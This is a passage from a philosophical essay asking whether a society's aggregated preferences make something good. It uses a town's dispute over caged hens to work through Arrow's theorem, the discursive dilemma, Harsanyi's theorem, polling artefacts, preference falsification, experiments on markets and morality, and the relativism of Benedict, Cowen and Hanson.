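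The town's three groups show why the theorem holds. Under the Pareto principle, at least one group always gets its way, namely the whole town when it agrees. Suppose the rule also lets the 600 abolitionists and reformers get their way whenever they agree. They all prefer the ban to doing nothing, so society must rank the ban above doing nothing. It must also put the tax somewhere:

- If society ranks the tax above doing nothing, the 300 reformers have got their way against the other 700 residents.
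- If society does not rank the tax above doing nothing, then the tax must come below the ban. Only the abolitionists rank the tax below the ban, so these 300 have got their way against the other 700.

Either way, a smaller group overrides everyone else on one pair of options. Independence means the group must prevail whenever people divide over that pair in the same way.

The group's power then extends to other pairs. Suppose the reformers can always impose the tax over doing nothing, and everyone prefers doing nothing to the ban. Society must then rank the tax above doing nothing and doing nothing above the ban, so by transitivity it must rank the tax above the ban, whatever the other 700 think of that pair. Similar steps give the reformers control of every pair. We can then divide the 300 reformers into two smaller groups and repeat the argument until only one person is left, who is a dictator.

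The political scientist William Riker took Arrow's theorem as proof that populist democracy is impossible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Amartya Sen took it to show that rankings contain too little information for a good social decision. Sen's reading seems better supported, because the theorem doesn't cover rules that also use how strongly people feel.

Asking less of society's ranking does not help much. Allan Gibbard proved in 1969 that if society's strict preferences must be transitive but its ties need not be, the remaining rules give every member of some fixed group a veto. If that group is the whole town, a single farm owner can stop society from ranking the ban above doing nothing.

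### The discursive dilemma

Voting on whether statements are true can also produce a contradiction. Suppose the council turns to the trimming of hens' beaks, which farmers do to stop the birds from injuring one another. It asks residents to judge three statements:

| | Trimming causes serious suffering | A practice that causes serious suffering is wrong | Trimming is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 residents | yes | yes | yes |
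| 350 residents | yes | no | no |
| 300 residents | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes (700) | yes (650) | no (650) |

Each person's answers are consistent. The 350 who reject the principle think that serious suffering is sometimes justified to prevent something worse, and the 300 who reject the factual claim think the birds barely feel the procedure. But a majority accepts each premise, and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them.

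Legal scholars noticed this problem in courts with several judges, and the philosopher Philip Pettit later called it the discursive dilemma. The council could let the votes on the premises decide and declare trimming wrong, or it could count only the votes on the conclusion and declare trimming acceptable without having a view about why.

Deciding by the premises can even produce a conclusion that everyone rejects. *Aggregating sets of judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) describes three employees who own their company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy a safety device. They agree to do it only if the danger is serious, the device works and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different one of these premises, so each premise passes by two votes to one. Deciding by the premises therefore means buying the device, although all three employees vote against it. Someone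 who favours this method could reply that the unanimity is misleading, since the employees have incompatible reasons for it.

A group can also contradict itself over several months. A political party might vote in January to cut taxes, in June to spend more on defence and in September not to cut other spending.

List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. They considered any method that accepts every consistent set of individual judgments and treats all people alike and all statements alike. If the statements include two unrelated claims and the claim that both are true, no such method can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgments for the group.

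With three people, the proof is short. Ruth accepts both that trimming causes serious suffering and that such practices are wrong. Omar accepts only the claim about suffering, and Anna accepts only the principle. Each of these statements therefore has two supporters:

- trimming causes serious suffering (Ruth and Omar);
- practices that cause serious suffering are wrong (Ruth and Anna);
- the other two statements are not both true (Omar and Anna).

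If a method treats all people alike and all statements alike, its result can depend only on how many people support each statement, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts all three, it contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, it also contradicts itself, because it must then hold that the claim about suffering and the principle are both true while rejecting each of them.

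Groups can avoid this inconsistency by giving something up. They can let a chairperson decide, which means no longer treating people equally. They can treat some statements as premises and infer the rest, but List and Pettit point out that nothing determines in advance which statements should be the premises. A resident who is surer that trimming is acceptable than of any general principle could reasonably start from that judgment and reject the principle that conflicts with it. Anna faced the same difficulty over dogs and hens, but here someone has to resolve it for the whole town.

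A group can also avoid contradicting itself by leaving some questions undecided. Suppose the town adopts a statement only if more than two-thirds of residents accept it. Any three majorities that large have at least one resident in common. She accepts all three statements, and because she is consistent, they cannot contradict one another. But the town would then hold, by 700 votes, that trimming causes serious suffering and have no view on whether trimming is wrong.

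A ranking is also a set of judgments, such as "the ban is better than doing nothing", so Condorcet's cycle has the same structure as the discursive dilemma. Later theorists proved a more general result about judgments, and Arrow's theorem follows from it, at least for rankings without ties.

### Whether discussion can prevent cycles

Cycles disappear if people's rankings fit a common pattern. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting is transitive if everyone sees the options as lying along one line and likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. Such rankings are called single-peaked. For example, someone who wants a tax rate of 20% will probably prefer 30% to 40%.

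In the town, the line could run from doing nothing, through the tax, to the ban. The abolitionists' ranking does not fit this line because they put the middle option last. If they ranked the tax second, it would beat doing nothing by 600 to 400 and the ban by 700 to 300. The tax would also be the favourite of the residents in the middle of the line, as Black's theorem implies.

Some evidence suggests that discussion moves people in this direction. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2012) compared people's preferences before and after Deliberative Polls, which are organised public discussions of an issue. Afterwards the preferences were closer to single-peaked. The researchers found larger changes on less prominent issues and among people who seemed to have deliberated more effectively, and growing agreement about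 what to do could not fully explain the changes.

Discussion does not always bring people together. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) finds that participants in three large deliberative polls changed places relative to one another instead of all moving the same way. In one poll, participants disagreed more on 9% of the items after the discussion. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because people can move further apart along a line they all recognise.

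Disputes over animals are often prominent, so discussion may help least with the moral questions that most need it. Also, the abolitionists have a moral reason for ranking the tax last. If they came to see the issue as a choice between more and less regulation, the cycle would disappear, but nobody would have shown that selling permission to be cruel is acceptable. Anyone who wants discussion to determine what is good has to explain why this way of seeing the issue is better than the abolitionists' way.

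### Letting other options matter

Independence may be the easiest of Arrow's conditions to give up. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, borrow an example in which someone must choose between two outcomes for five children. In the first, four children get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of a painful illness. In the second, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured. Four of the five children prefer the first outcome. A rule that uses only the children's rankings of these two outcomes leaves out the fact that each of the four would lose one toy under the second, while the fifth would lose her life under the first.

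We can see how little the extra toy matters to the healthy children by comparing the choice with outcomes in which one of them dies of the illness. Each would presumably give up a toy to avoid even a small chance of dying.

Peitler and Schlag propose two rules that score each person's options from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best and add up the scores. Their "menu-contingent" rule sets this scale using only the available options. If the only options are the cure and the extra toys, the toys win by four points to one and the fifth child dies. Their "setting-contingent" rule sets the scale using every possible option, including those in which a different child dies. Losing one toy then lowers each healthy child's score by perhaps a thousandth of a point, so the cure scores nearly 5 and the extra toys score 4.

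The setting-contingent rule handles this case much better, but someone has to decide which options count as possible. Suppose each resident places their middle option halfway between their best and worst. With only the three available policies, doing nothing scores 550, the tax 500 and the ban 450. Now suppose we also count closing every egg farm as an option, though nobody has proposed it. The opponents dread this so much that the ban rises to 0.8 on their scale and the tax to 0.9. If the other residents rank closing the farms between their best and worst options, their scores do not change. The ban now wins with 770, against 660 for the tax and 550 for doing nothing, although nobody feels differently about any of the three.

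Peitler and Schlag warn that a planner who can tailor the context to each case could justify almost any choice, so they recommend using only their two rules. They suggest the menu-contingent rule for bargaining and the setting-contingent rule for public policy. But they conclude that each rule rests on a moral judgment about what may matter, and that no single rule suits every situation.

Giving up independence can also reward dishonest voting. Under the Borda count, doing nothing beat the ban by 2,100 to 1,900. The reformers prefer the ban to doing nothing, and if they falsely rank the ban first and the tax second, the ban wins with 2,200. Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that any rule will sometimes reward a voter for misstating her ranking if it always picks a single winner, allows at least three options to win and has no dictator. The ballots may then record voters' tactics instead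 of what they want.

### Harsanyi's theorem and strength of preference

Peitler and Schlag's rules depend on how strongly people prefer one option to another, which rankings alone do not show. A standard way to measure that strength is to ask what risks a person would accept. If a reformer is indifferent between the ban and a lottery with a 70% chance of the tax and a 30% chance of doing nothing, we can give the tax a utility of 1, doing nothing 0 and the ban 0.7.

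In 1955 Harsanyi proved a theorem about combining such utilities. Suppose that every person, and society too, ranks lotteries by expected utility. Suppose also that society is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. Then society's utility for an option *x* must be a weighted sum of people's utilities, apart from a constant that makes no difference to the ranking:

*W*(*x*) = *w*₁*u*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*u*₂(*x*) + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ(*x*)

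Here *u*ᵢ(*x*) is person *i*'s utility and *w*ᵢ is that person's weight. Unlike the sum in Mori's theorem, this one includes whatever people want for others. The result holds mainly because a coin toss between the ban and the tax gives each resident the average of their utilities for the two, and must do the same for society. A weighted sum preserves these averages, but a formula that squared people's utilities, for example, would not.

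Harsanyi's theorem makes it hard to value equality separately from people's own preferences. The post *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, which discusses how an AI system might act on everyone's preferences, argues that anyone who adds a term for equality risks choosing something that everyone thinks is worse.

One can reply that society need not rank lotteries by expected utility. When Karim and Luke both need the only hospital bed, many people would think it fairer to toss a coin than to give the bed to either outright. A weighted sum can't rank the toss above both outcomes, because the toss's value is the average of theirs. This seems a good reason to doubt that a fair society must meet Harsanyi's conditions, even if a rational individual must.

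The theorem also assumes that people agree about the probabilities. If some residents expect the ban to close the farms and others don't, they disagree about facts as well as values. Philippe Mongin proved that society then cannot, in general, both respect unanimous preferences and rank its options by expected utility.

### Comparing one person's preferences with another's

Even if we accept all of Harsanyi's conditions, his theorem does not determine what the weights should be. Multiplying all of a resident's utilities by ten still describes the same preferences, but makes them count ten times as much in the sum. Equal weights therefore mean nothing until someone has put everyone's utilities on a common scale. For example, weighting the town's votes by what people have at stake requires comparing the stakes of different residents. Asking each resident about lotteries can't provide that comparison,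 because the answers show only how strong that resident's preferences are relative to one another.

Arrow thought such comparisons between people had no meaning. That seems too strong, since the dying child clearly has more at stake than the children who would lose a toy. But in most political disputes, it is less clear who has more at stake.

Money provides a common scale, but it can give a different answer from Peitler and Schlag's. They describe a company that can either charge students $20 and adults $35, or charge everyone $30. The single price gives consumers a larger total benefit in dollars, $82,500 against $71,250, but it cuts the students' benefit from $10,000 to $2,500. If we instead measure each group's benefit as a share of the most it could get, and the groups are equally large, separate prices are better. Using shares treats everyone's best possible outcome as equally important,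 so people who can pay more lose the extra weight they have in a dollar total.

If the scale treats everyone's best outcome as equally important, a resident content with cheap food and one satisfied only by caviar get the same score when each has what they want. It is not obviously fair to treat them as equally well off, or to spend far more on the second. We could measure people's resources instead of their satisfaction, but then someone has to decide which resources matter.

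The type of comparison also affects which rules we can use. If we can compare how well off people are, we can choose the policy that is best for whoever ends up worst off. If we can compare how much people gain and lose, we can choose the policy with the largest total gain. Suppose banning the cages would make 600 residents slightly better off and the poorest 50 slightly worse off. The ban might produce the larger total gain, but keeping the cages would be better for the worst off. Even if we knew everyone's welfare exactly, we would still have to choose between these rules.

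People who hold a value sacred do not fit into the sum. Under expected utility theory, a person who prefers a new hospital to no change, and no change to seeing a hen caged, must accept some tiny risk of the caged hen for a good enough chance of the hospital. A resident who thinks that nobody may ever cage a hen would refuse, however small the risk. Unless we cap her concern, it outweighs the preferences of the other 999 residents and makes her a dictator about cages, but any cap is a judgment about the value of hens that she rejects.

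### Whether reasonable rules agree

A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that these problems seldom arise. If all rankings were equally common, cycles would be likely in large electorates, but even small systematic departures from that assumption can make them much rarer. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) cites several studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. And if 950 of the town's residents put the ban first, it wins under majority voting, the Borda count and a simple vote for favourites.

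However, voting rules can produce different winners even without a cycle. Suppose again that the abolitionists move the tax up to second place, so that majority voting ranks the tax first, the ban second and doing nothing last. If each resident votes only for their favourite, doing nothing still wins with 400 votes, although the other 600 now think it is the worst option.

The defender might say that a vote for favourites fails to show what the town prefers, just as a shopper's choice fails to show what she prefers when she misreads a label. That seems right for the worst rules, since nobody would call a ranking society's choice if one person dictated it. But the meaning of "society's choice" does not determine whether to use majority voting or the Borda count, or how to weigh a strong preference against several weak ones. Voting on which rule to use might not settle the matter either, since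 three groups' rankings of three rules could form a cycle, just as their rankings of three policies did.

Arrow's theorem also applies to one person weighing several criteria, such as the price, size and location of a house, yet nobody concludes that house buyers have no preferences. A buyer can decide for herself that location matters twice as much to her as size. But a society's members may disagree about whether one resident's interests matter twice as much as another's, and someone then has to combine their views about that too.

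The defender could make the weaker claim that a thing is good when every reasonable rule would choose it. This version avoids most of the contradictions and still implies that whatever nearly everyone strongly opposes is bad. It isn't absurd for a theory of the good to leave some questions unanswered, but this one would leave open whether the town should ban cages, tax the eggs or do nothing. The defender would also need a standard for which rules are reasonable. As with the choice of electorate, using society's choices to set that standard would be circular.

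## How totals and averages hide contradictions

Even when every reasonable voting rule picks the same option, the total can look more settled than the people behind it.

### Random answers and shared errors

Suppose a pollster asks all 1,000 adults whether to ban the cages. This time 300 firmly say yes and 100 firmly say no. The other 600 have no settled view and answer at random, with even odds, so about 300 of them say yes, bringing the total in favour to about 60%. A month later the pollster asks the same people and gets about 60% again, since chance alone would rarely move the total by more than three points. Yet about 300 people have changed their answer, 150 in each direction. Of the roughly 450 who say yes both times, about 150 have no settled view and do so by chance.

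The totals would be the same if 600 people were firmly in favour and 400 firmly against. To tell the two towns apart, the pollster has to match each person's first answer with their second, which is impossible if the second poll uses a new sample.

The political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro argued in *The Rational Public* (1992) that the public's collective opinions are stable and coherent even though many individuals' answers are shaky. Random errors cancel out over many answers, and when people really change their minds, they often do so in opposite directions.

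This works well if people have views and sometimes misreport them. If 700 residents favour the ban, 300 oppose it and everyone gives the wrong answer one time in ten, the poll will show about 66% in favour. That is slightly too low, but the majority side still leads, and the total is a much better guide to the town's views than one answer is to one resident's. The 600 coin-tossers are different because they have no view to report. Their answers leave the same side in the lead but shrink its majority from 75% of the people with firm views to 60% of everyone. If the ban needs two-thirds of the votes, it will fail because of people who have no opinion on it.

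The economist Bryan Caplan replied in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that many errors share a direction and so do not cancel. He thought, for example, that voters tend to underestimate the benefits of foreign trade. A loaded question can also push answers in one direction. If the pollster asks whether the council should "force up egg prices by banning cages", perhaps 70% of the coin-tossers will say no. Only 180 of them then say yes, so total support falls to 480, or 48%, and the town appears to oppose the ban even though nobody with a firm view has changed it.

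A larger poll would not help. In a city of a million people divided in the same way, chance would hardly affect the result, and the loaded question would produce almost exactly 48%. The assumed 20-point shift among the undecided is not especially large, since rewording the disease problem moved philosophers' answers by 47 points.

Whether Page and Shapiro or Caplan is right therefore depends on the question and how people came to their answers. For a factual question, we can sometimes check the public's answers against the facts to see whether the errors lean one way. A defender of the constitutive claim has no such check for a moral question. She could try to count only the firm answers, 300 to 100, but firmness is hard to detect, as the experiments on choice blindness showed, and she would exclude the other 600 people. If she counts everyone, she adds the guesses of the undecided to other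 people's convictions, and the wording of the question determines which side wins.

### When everyone prefers one option and the average favours the other

Averages can mislead even if every answer is firm. Suppose half the town's adults are strict about farming and give low scores to every way of keeping hens, while the other half are lenient. The council wants scores out of 10 for open barns and for large cages. Every resident would give the barns one point more than the cages. But the pollster asks about barns mostly outside a vegetarian café, and about cages mostly at the farmers' market:

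| | Barns | Large cages |
|---|---|---|
| Score from strict residents | 3 | 2 |
| Score from lenient residents | 8 | 7 |
| Strict share of those asked | 80% | 20% |
| Average score | 4 | 6 |

The cages win by two points, although everyone prefers the barns. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. A university can admit a higher percentage of women than men in every department but a lower percentage overall, if women apply mostly to the departments that reject most applicants.

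The reversal can happen only because the two options have different mixtures of scorers. *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (2017) explains that the reversal is mathematically impossible if each group of scorers has the same weight for both options. The gap between the overall averages is then an average of the gaps within each group, so if the barns score higher in every group, they must score higher overall. If half the people asked about each option were strict, the barns would score 5.5 and the cages 4.5.

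In the town, the unequal weights come from a badly run survey. In *Accounting for Context*, Szabo and Modgil (2025) use unequal weights deliberately when they consider how an AI system could combine the verdicts of several ethical theories. Each theory scores each action and has a weight, called a moral credence, which stands for the share of people who endorse it. Szabo and Modgil argue that these weights should change with the circumstances, because a theory can be a more reliable guide to some actions than to others.

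In one example, a small firefighting robot in a hospital in a blockaded country can save only one of two rooms. One contains scarce insulin that many diabetics may need, and the other contains an unconscious patient. Act utilitarianism, which judges each action by its consequences, scores saving the insulin 1 and saving the patient 0. Two-level utilitarianism, which follows rules where it has them and otherwise calculates consequences, scores them 4 and 3, so both theories favour saving the insulin.

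The starting weights are 0.6 for act utilitarianism and 0.4 for the two-level theory. The robot has too little computing power to predict consequences well, so Szabo and Modgil cut a theory's weight to a tenth wherever its score depends on a prediction:

- For the left room, both scores depend on predicting how long the blockade will last. Both weights fall by the same proportion, and rescaling them to add up to 1 brings them back to 0.6 and 0.4. The combined score is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 4 = 2.2.
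- For the right room, the two-level theory relies on a rule about saving lives, so only act utilitarianism loses weight. After rescaling, the weights are about 0.13 and 0.87, and the combined score is 0.13 × 0 + 0.87 × 3, or about 2.61.

The robot saves the patient, although both theories prefer the insulin. Szabo and Modgil prove that a broad class of methods can violate unanimity in this way, but they do not consider this a defect.

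They have a point, because the two theories agree only by relying on the same unreliable forecast, much as the two duellists agreed only through error. But the method discounts the forecast oddly, because after rescaling, nothing shows that both scores for the left room are unreliable. The right room wins because its weight has moved to the theory that gives higher scores to everything, just as the cages won because lenient people scored them. If we subtract 3 from both of the two-level theory's scores, its score for the left room is still one point higher, but the left room now wins by 1 to 0. With equal weights, the subtraction would not have changed the ranking. Anyone who uses unequal weights therefore has to justify where each theory's scale starts, as well as how reliable the theory is.

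The same option was better according to every resident and every theory, but averaging the scores produced a combined ranking that contradicted this shared one. A reader who saw only the final scores could not detect the contradiction.

### Opinions that people conceal

People sometimes publicly state a preference that differs from their private one because of what they think others will accept, which the economist Timur Kuran called "preference falsification". If enough people do this, they may all conclude that hardly anyone agrees with them. Psychologists call the result "pluralistic ignorance": most people hold an opinion but believe that most others hold the opposite one. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) mentions two historical examples. Many people in the late Soviet Union opposed the regime but thought that others supported it, and in 1968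 most white Americans greatly overestimated how many other white people favoured racial segregation.

Suppose the town votes on the cage ban by a show of hands, and each of the 600 supporters will raise a hand only if she expects at least 300 others to do so. If everyone expects about 100 hands, no one raises one, which seems to confirm that the ban is unpopular. If everyone expects 500, all 600 supporters raise their hands. The recorded support can therefore be 0 or 600 even though the residents' private views are the same.

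Bursztyn and colleagues tested whether something like this was happening in Saudi Arabia, where husbands commonly have the final say on whether their wives take a job. They recruited 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh for sessions of 30 men from the same area. The average participant knew 15 of the other 29 men in his session. In an anonymous survey, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home. The researchers then offered the men a reward for guessing how many others in their session had agreed, and about three-quarters guessed too low.

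Half of the men then learned the true number for their session. At the end, every man chose between an online gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching service. Of the men who had not learned the number, 23% chose the service. The share was 9 percentage points higher among men who had learned it, and the whole increase came from those who had underestimated the support around them.

Three to five months later, the researchers telephoned the men again. Among those who had not received the information, 6% said their wives had applied for a job outside the home and 1% said their wives had interviewed for one. These figures were 10 and 5 percentage points higher among the informed men. The experiment was too small to show whether more of their wives had found work.

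Perhaps the men had told the researchers what they thought an academic would like to hear. To check, Bursztyn and colleagues ran a national survey of about 1,500 married men. When asked directly, 82% agreed with the same statement. Some respondents instead saw a list of policy positions and reported only how many they supported. Half of these lists included the statement about women's work. The researchers compared the average counts for lists with and without the statement, which let them estimate support for it without knowing any individual's answer. The estimate was 80%, so few men seem to have lied.

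They may not have been lying to their neighbours either. In a further survey, many men said they rarely discussed the subject with male friends and relatives, and these men misjudged others' opinions far more than men who often discussed it. Silence may be enough to create pluralistic ignorance, even if no one states a false preference.

In the national survey, only 4% of the men had a wife working outside the home. An observer who treated custom as society's choice would have concluded that Saudi men overwhelmingly opposed women working outside the home. A defender of the constitutive claim has good reason to reject that conclusion, because the custom rested partly on a mistake about other people's opinions, much as a purchase can rest on a misread label.

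Some of the men resolved the conflict by changing what they did once they knew what their neighbours thought, but about two-thirds of the informed men still took the gift card. Many of them may not have been contradicting themselves, since a man can think women should be allowed to work without wanting his own wife to, and some wives may not have wanted a job. Private opinion also depends on the question asked. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of students in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's work, but found markedly different patterns in answers about how such work affects families.

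All the percentages from the men's surveys also measure what men think women should be allowed to do. In a separate experiment, a Saudi survey company offered about 300 women a choice between interviewing people by phone from home and interviewing them in shopping malls for 20% more pay. Of the women given no extra information, 18% chose the malls. Among those the company first told about the 82% figure, the share was 15 percentage points higher. The women's choices depended partly on what they believed men would approve of, so a count of those choices would also have reflected their mistaken beliefs about men's views.

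### Markets and the lives of mice

Institutions can also lead people to act against their own view of what is right, by dividing responsibility for an outcome. In *Morals and Markets*, Falk and Szech (2013) offered people in Germany money to let a mouse be killed. The mice were healthy, but laboratories no longer needed them and would have killed them anyway, which participants learned only afterwards. If a participant turned down the money, the experimenters bought the mouse and looked after it.

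Of the people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 and let the mouse die. In another version, a buyer and a seller bargained over how to split €20, and the mouse died if they reached a deal. Of these sellers, 72% were willing to accept €10 or less. Discover's *Markets Make Us Less Moral* reports 76% for a market with several buyers and sellers. It also reports that market and individual decisions differed little when the experimenters replaced the mouse with a coupon. In the University of Bonn's announcement, *Researchers present causal evidence on how markets affect moral values* (2013), Szech suggested that traders share the guilt, see others breaking the same norm and concentrate on profit.

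However, the people who decided alone did so once, while the traders bargained for ten rounds and Falk and Szech counted each seller's lowest price. A seller who weakened in a single round therefore counted as willing to kill. Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, separated the two explanations, using a charity's payment for a leprosy patient's surgery in place of the mouse. Participants who took the money, up to 20 Swiss francs, cancelled the donation. The share willing to do so for 10 francs or less was:

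| | One round | Ten rounds (lowest price) |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding alone | 41.2% | 69.4% |
| Bargaining in a market | 41.8% | 74.5% |

Comparing one round of deciding alone with ten rounds in a market reproduces Falk and Szech's result. But repetition makes a significant difference, while the market does not when the number of rounds is the same.

Among the 98 people who decided alone ten times, the share willing to accept 10 francs or less was fairly stable from round to round, yet 57 people changed their price at least once. If we judge each person by their least moral round, 69% were willing to cancel the surgery for 10 francs. The figure falls to 57% if we use each person's median price, and to 42% if we use their most moral round. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people may treat one generous choice as a licence for a selfish one later. If so, the changes are not random errors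 around a true price, and we have no special reason to treat any of the three percentages as the group's real view.

In *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues tested whether competition affects moral behaviour. They had 45 research teams each design an online experiment, then randomly assigned 18,123 participants to the designs. In one design, people solved puzzles and reported their own scores, and some could win a bonus by reporting a higher score than a rival. In another, people competed for a prize and then decided how much of a separate sum to give to charity.

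On average, competition made behaviour slightly worse, by about 0.09 standard deviations. If behaviour follows a bell curve, a randomly chosen competitor would act worse than a randomly chosen non-competitor about 52% of the time, instead of 50%. But the effect varied between designs much more than chance would explain. Competition had a clear harmful effect in four designs and a clear beneficial effect in one. The spread that Huber and colleagues estimated implies that competition would improve behaviour in roughly three designs out of ten, so their average also hides opposite results. Participants competed online against strangers, and the effect might differ among people who know each other.

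In Falk and Szech's two-person market, either trader could have saved the mouse by refusing to trade. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, put 128 people into groups of eight, where no one could save the mice alone. Each person could take €10 or refuse it, and if even one person took it, eight mice died. At least one person in every group took the money, so all the groups' mice died. Overall, 58.6% of people in groups took it, compared with 46.0% of people who decided alone about one mouse.

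Most of those extra deaths came from the rule, not from any change in people's behaviour. Any one member can kill all the mice by taking the money, so the mice survive only if all eight members refuse. If each has a 46% chance of taking the money, the chance that all eight refuse is less than 1%. A similar rule applies in a town where any farmer may sell caged eggs, because one seller is enough to put them on sale.

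People also responded to the rule. Suppose each member of a group of eight considers the deaths of the eight mice as bad as losing €40. She would refuse €10 to save them if she were deciding alone. In the group, if she thinks there is only a 10% chance that everyone else will refuse, refusing is worth only €4 to her, so she takes the €10. If all eight reason this way, each gains €10 but suffers a loss she values at €40, and all of them would have preferred that everyone refuse. In the experiment, people who thought their decision was less likely to matter were more likely to take the money. But Falk and colleagues asked about these beliefs only after people had chosen, so some may have adjusted their beliefs to excuse themselves.

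A person can, without contradicting herself, think a trade is wrong and still make it because refusing would achieve nothing, just as a shopper can buy caged eggs and vote against them. In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets*, Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman (2024) studied markets in which each trade cancelled a donation for measles vaccines. When each person could trade only one unit, 16% tried to make trades that brought them a tiny gain and did comparatively large harm. When any one trader could supply the whole market, so that one person's refusal would not prevent the harm, 83% did. Yet people rated trading as about equally inappropriate in both markets.

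People in the second market traded about as much as completely selfish traders would have. An observer who took that volume as the group's choice would have concluded that the traders did not care about the vaccines, although on average they disapproved of what they were doing. A trader may have seen no point in refusing because someone else would have made the trade anyway. But if she thought trading was wrong regardless, she still acted against her own judgment.

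## Whether what a society actually chooses is good because it is chosen

Suppose every resident of the town has settled views and reports them honestly, and every reasonable way of combining those views produces a ban on cages. We would then know what the town chose. The constitutive claim, that the ban is good because the town chose it, would still need its own argument.

### Benedict's argument from varying customs

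The best-known argument starts from how much customs vary. Benedict's *Anthropology and the Abnormal* (1934) collects cases in which one society honours what another treats as a sickness. Among the Shasta of California, a woman who fell rigid to the ground in a trance was on her way to becoming a shaman with great authority. On the Melanesian island of Dobu, people so feared poison that no woman left her cooking pot unattended, and they took a good harvest as proof that the gardener had stolen from his neighbours by magic. Everyone there thought that one man, who was cheerful and liked to help others, was crazy.

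The Kwakiutl, on the Pacific coast of North America, treated even a relative's death as an insult they had to wipe out. When a chief's sister and her daughter failed to return from a trip, his warriors killed seven men and two children they found asleep and came home feeling good, although nobody claimed that the victims had anything to do with the deaths.

Benedict compared customs to the sounds of a language. A society selects a few of the possible ways of behaving and builds on them, as a language does with the sounds people can make. She thought both selections were unconscious. She concluded that morality is "a convenient term for socially approved habits". She wrote that people would rather call something morally good than habitual, but that historically the two phrases mean the same.

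Benedict's cases show that societies have different moral codes, though perhaps less neatly than she thought, since critics say such anthropology made each culture look more uniform than it was. But her conclusion is about what goodness is, and that does not follow from variation alone. Countries once disagreed about the cause of cholera, and nobody infers that the cause differed from country to country.

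A relativist can answer that evidence settled the dispute about cholera and that nothing similar has happened in ethics. J. David Velleman makes this case in LibreTexts' *Foundations for Moral Relativism* with what he calls a pair of observations, not an argument: people have lived by incompatible norms, and nobody has ever shown that one set of norms is universally valid. He accepts that they do not prove that no universal morality exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that unresolvable disagreement would also fit two other views, that there are moral truths nobody can know and that moral judgments are neither true nor false.

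Jesse Prinz offers a premise that could fill the gap. He argues that an action is wrong if and only if some observer feels disapproval towards it, and he supports this with studies linking moral judgments to emotions. If he is right, the same action can be wrong for one person and right for another when their feelings about it conflict. His argument is better than Benedict's because he explains what makes a moral judgment true. But emotions could accompany moral judgments without making them true, just as fear accompanies the judgment that a dog is dangerous. Prinz's premise also makes wrongness depend on the feelings of whoever is judging, so a defender of the constitutive claim would still have to explain why a society's total should replace those feelings.

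Another problem with Benedict's definition is that people's habits can differ from what they approve of. In the town, 700 people habitually buy eggs from caged hens, but 600 want to ban the cages. The customs she described are also hard to call a choice, since she thought they grew out of historical accidents without anyone deciding on them. And she allowed that a small core of right and wrong might turn out to be common to all humans.

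### Cowen and Hanson on "what we want"

Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson disagree about a more deliberate kind of choice. In his book *Stubborn Attachments*, Cowen argues that "what we want" is not enough to define the good. People crave refined sugar, buy lottery tickets at terrible odds and sometimes act out of spite, so we often have to judge their preferences by other values, such as justice and beauty. In Cato Unbound (2019), Cowen calls himself a pluralist who thinks, for example, that kinder relations at work can be good beyond what they add to people's happiness.

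Hanson replies in *Moral Choices Reveal Preferences* that Cowen is considering only the wants of the people we are making decisions about. Suppose residents want cheap sweets, but a health board also cares about their health and imposes a tax on sweets. Cowen could say that the residents' wants did not determine what was good. Hanson would look at the board's wants instead. If the board approves every measure that saves a life for less than $2 million and rejects every measure that costs more, an observer can infer how it values lives against money.

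The same is true of justice, beauty or anything else that makes a consistent difference to the board's decisions. Hanson concludes that our moral preferences exactly describe our concepts of the good and of justice. He treats inconsistent choices as consistent preferences plus avoidable error, the assumption that gave such different results in Anna's case.

Much of this dispute is about who "we" are, and Hanson seems right on that point. Someone can care about ten different things and still have consistent preferences, so pluralism about value does not show that wants leave anything out. But his argument applies to any consistent choices. If a board always refused treatment to one ethnic group, its choices would also reveal preferences, and these would describe its idea of justice just as exactly. The argument therefore supports a claim about what people think is good. It supports a claim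 about what is good only if there is nothing for their idea to be right or wrong about, which is the point in dispute.

A reader made a similar objection in the comments on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. The reader accepted that our consistent choices reflect our conception of the good, but asked whether that conception can be wrong even when people are at their most deliberate. As an example, the reader mentioned the millions who chose to live in crowded, filthy cities during the plague. Someone replied that almost anyone can be wrong about almost anything.

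The plague is an imperfect example because people who moved to those cities presumably valued their health and didn't know how the disease spread. A defender of the constitutive claim can therefore say they were wrong about a fact, not about the good. But if people can know all the facts and still be wrong about what is good, their choices do not define it.

A society's choices also mix its moral preferences with its other preferences. In *Dealism, Futarchy, and Hypocrisy*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson observes that people want to be moral but also want other things, and sometimes settle for less morality to get them. To separate the moral preferences from the rest, an observer has to decide which choices were moral ones, which requires already having some idea of what morality is.

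### Moral deals

Hanson also points out that people often have to act before they agree about what is right. He suggests that they look for moral deals, which are verifiable agreements that give each side more of what it wants morally. Suppose one group in the town thinks that caging hens is a grave wrong, and another thinks the same about opening shops on Sundays. Each group rates its own reform at +10 and the other's at −3. If the town adopts both, each group rates the result at +7 and thinks the town has become morally better.

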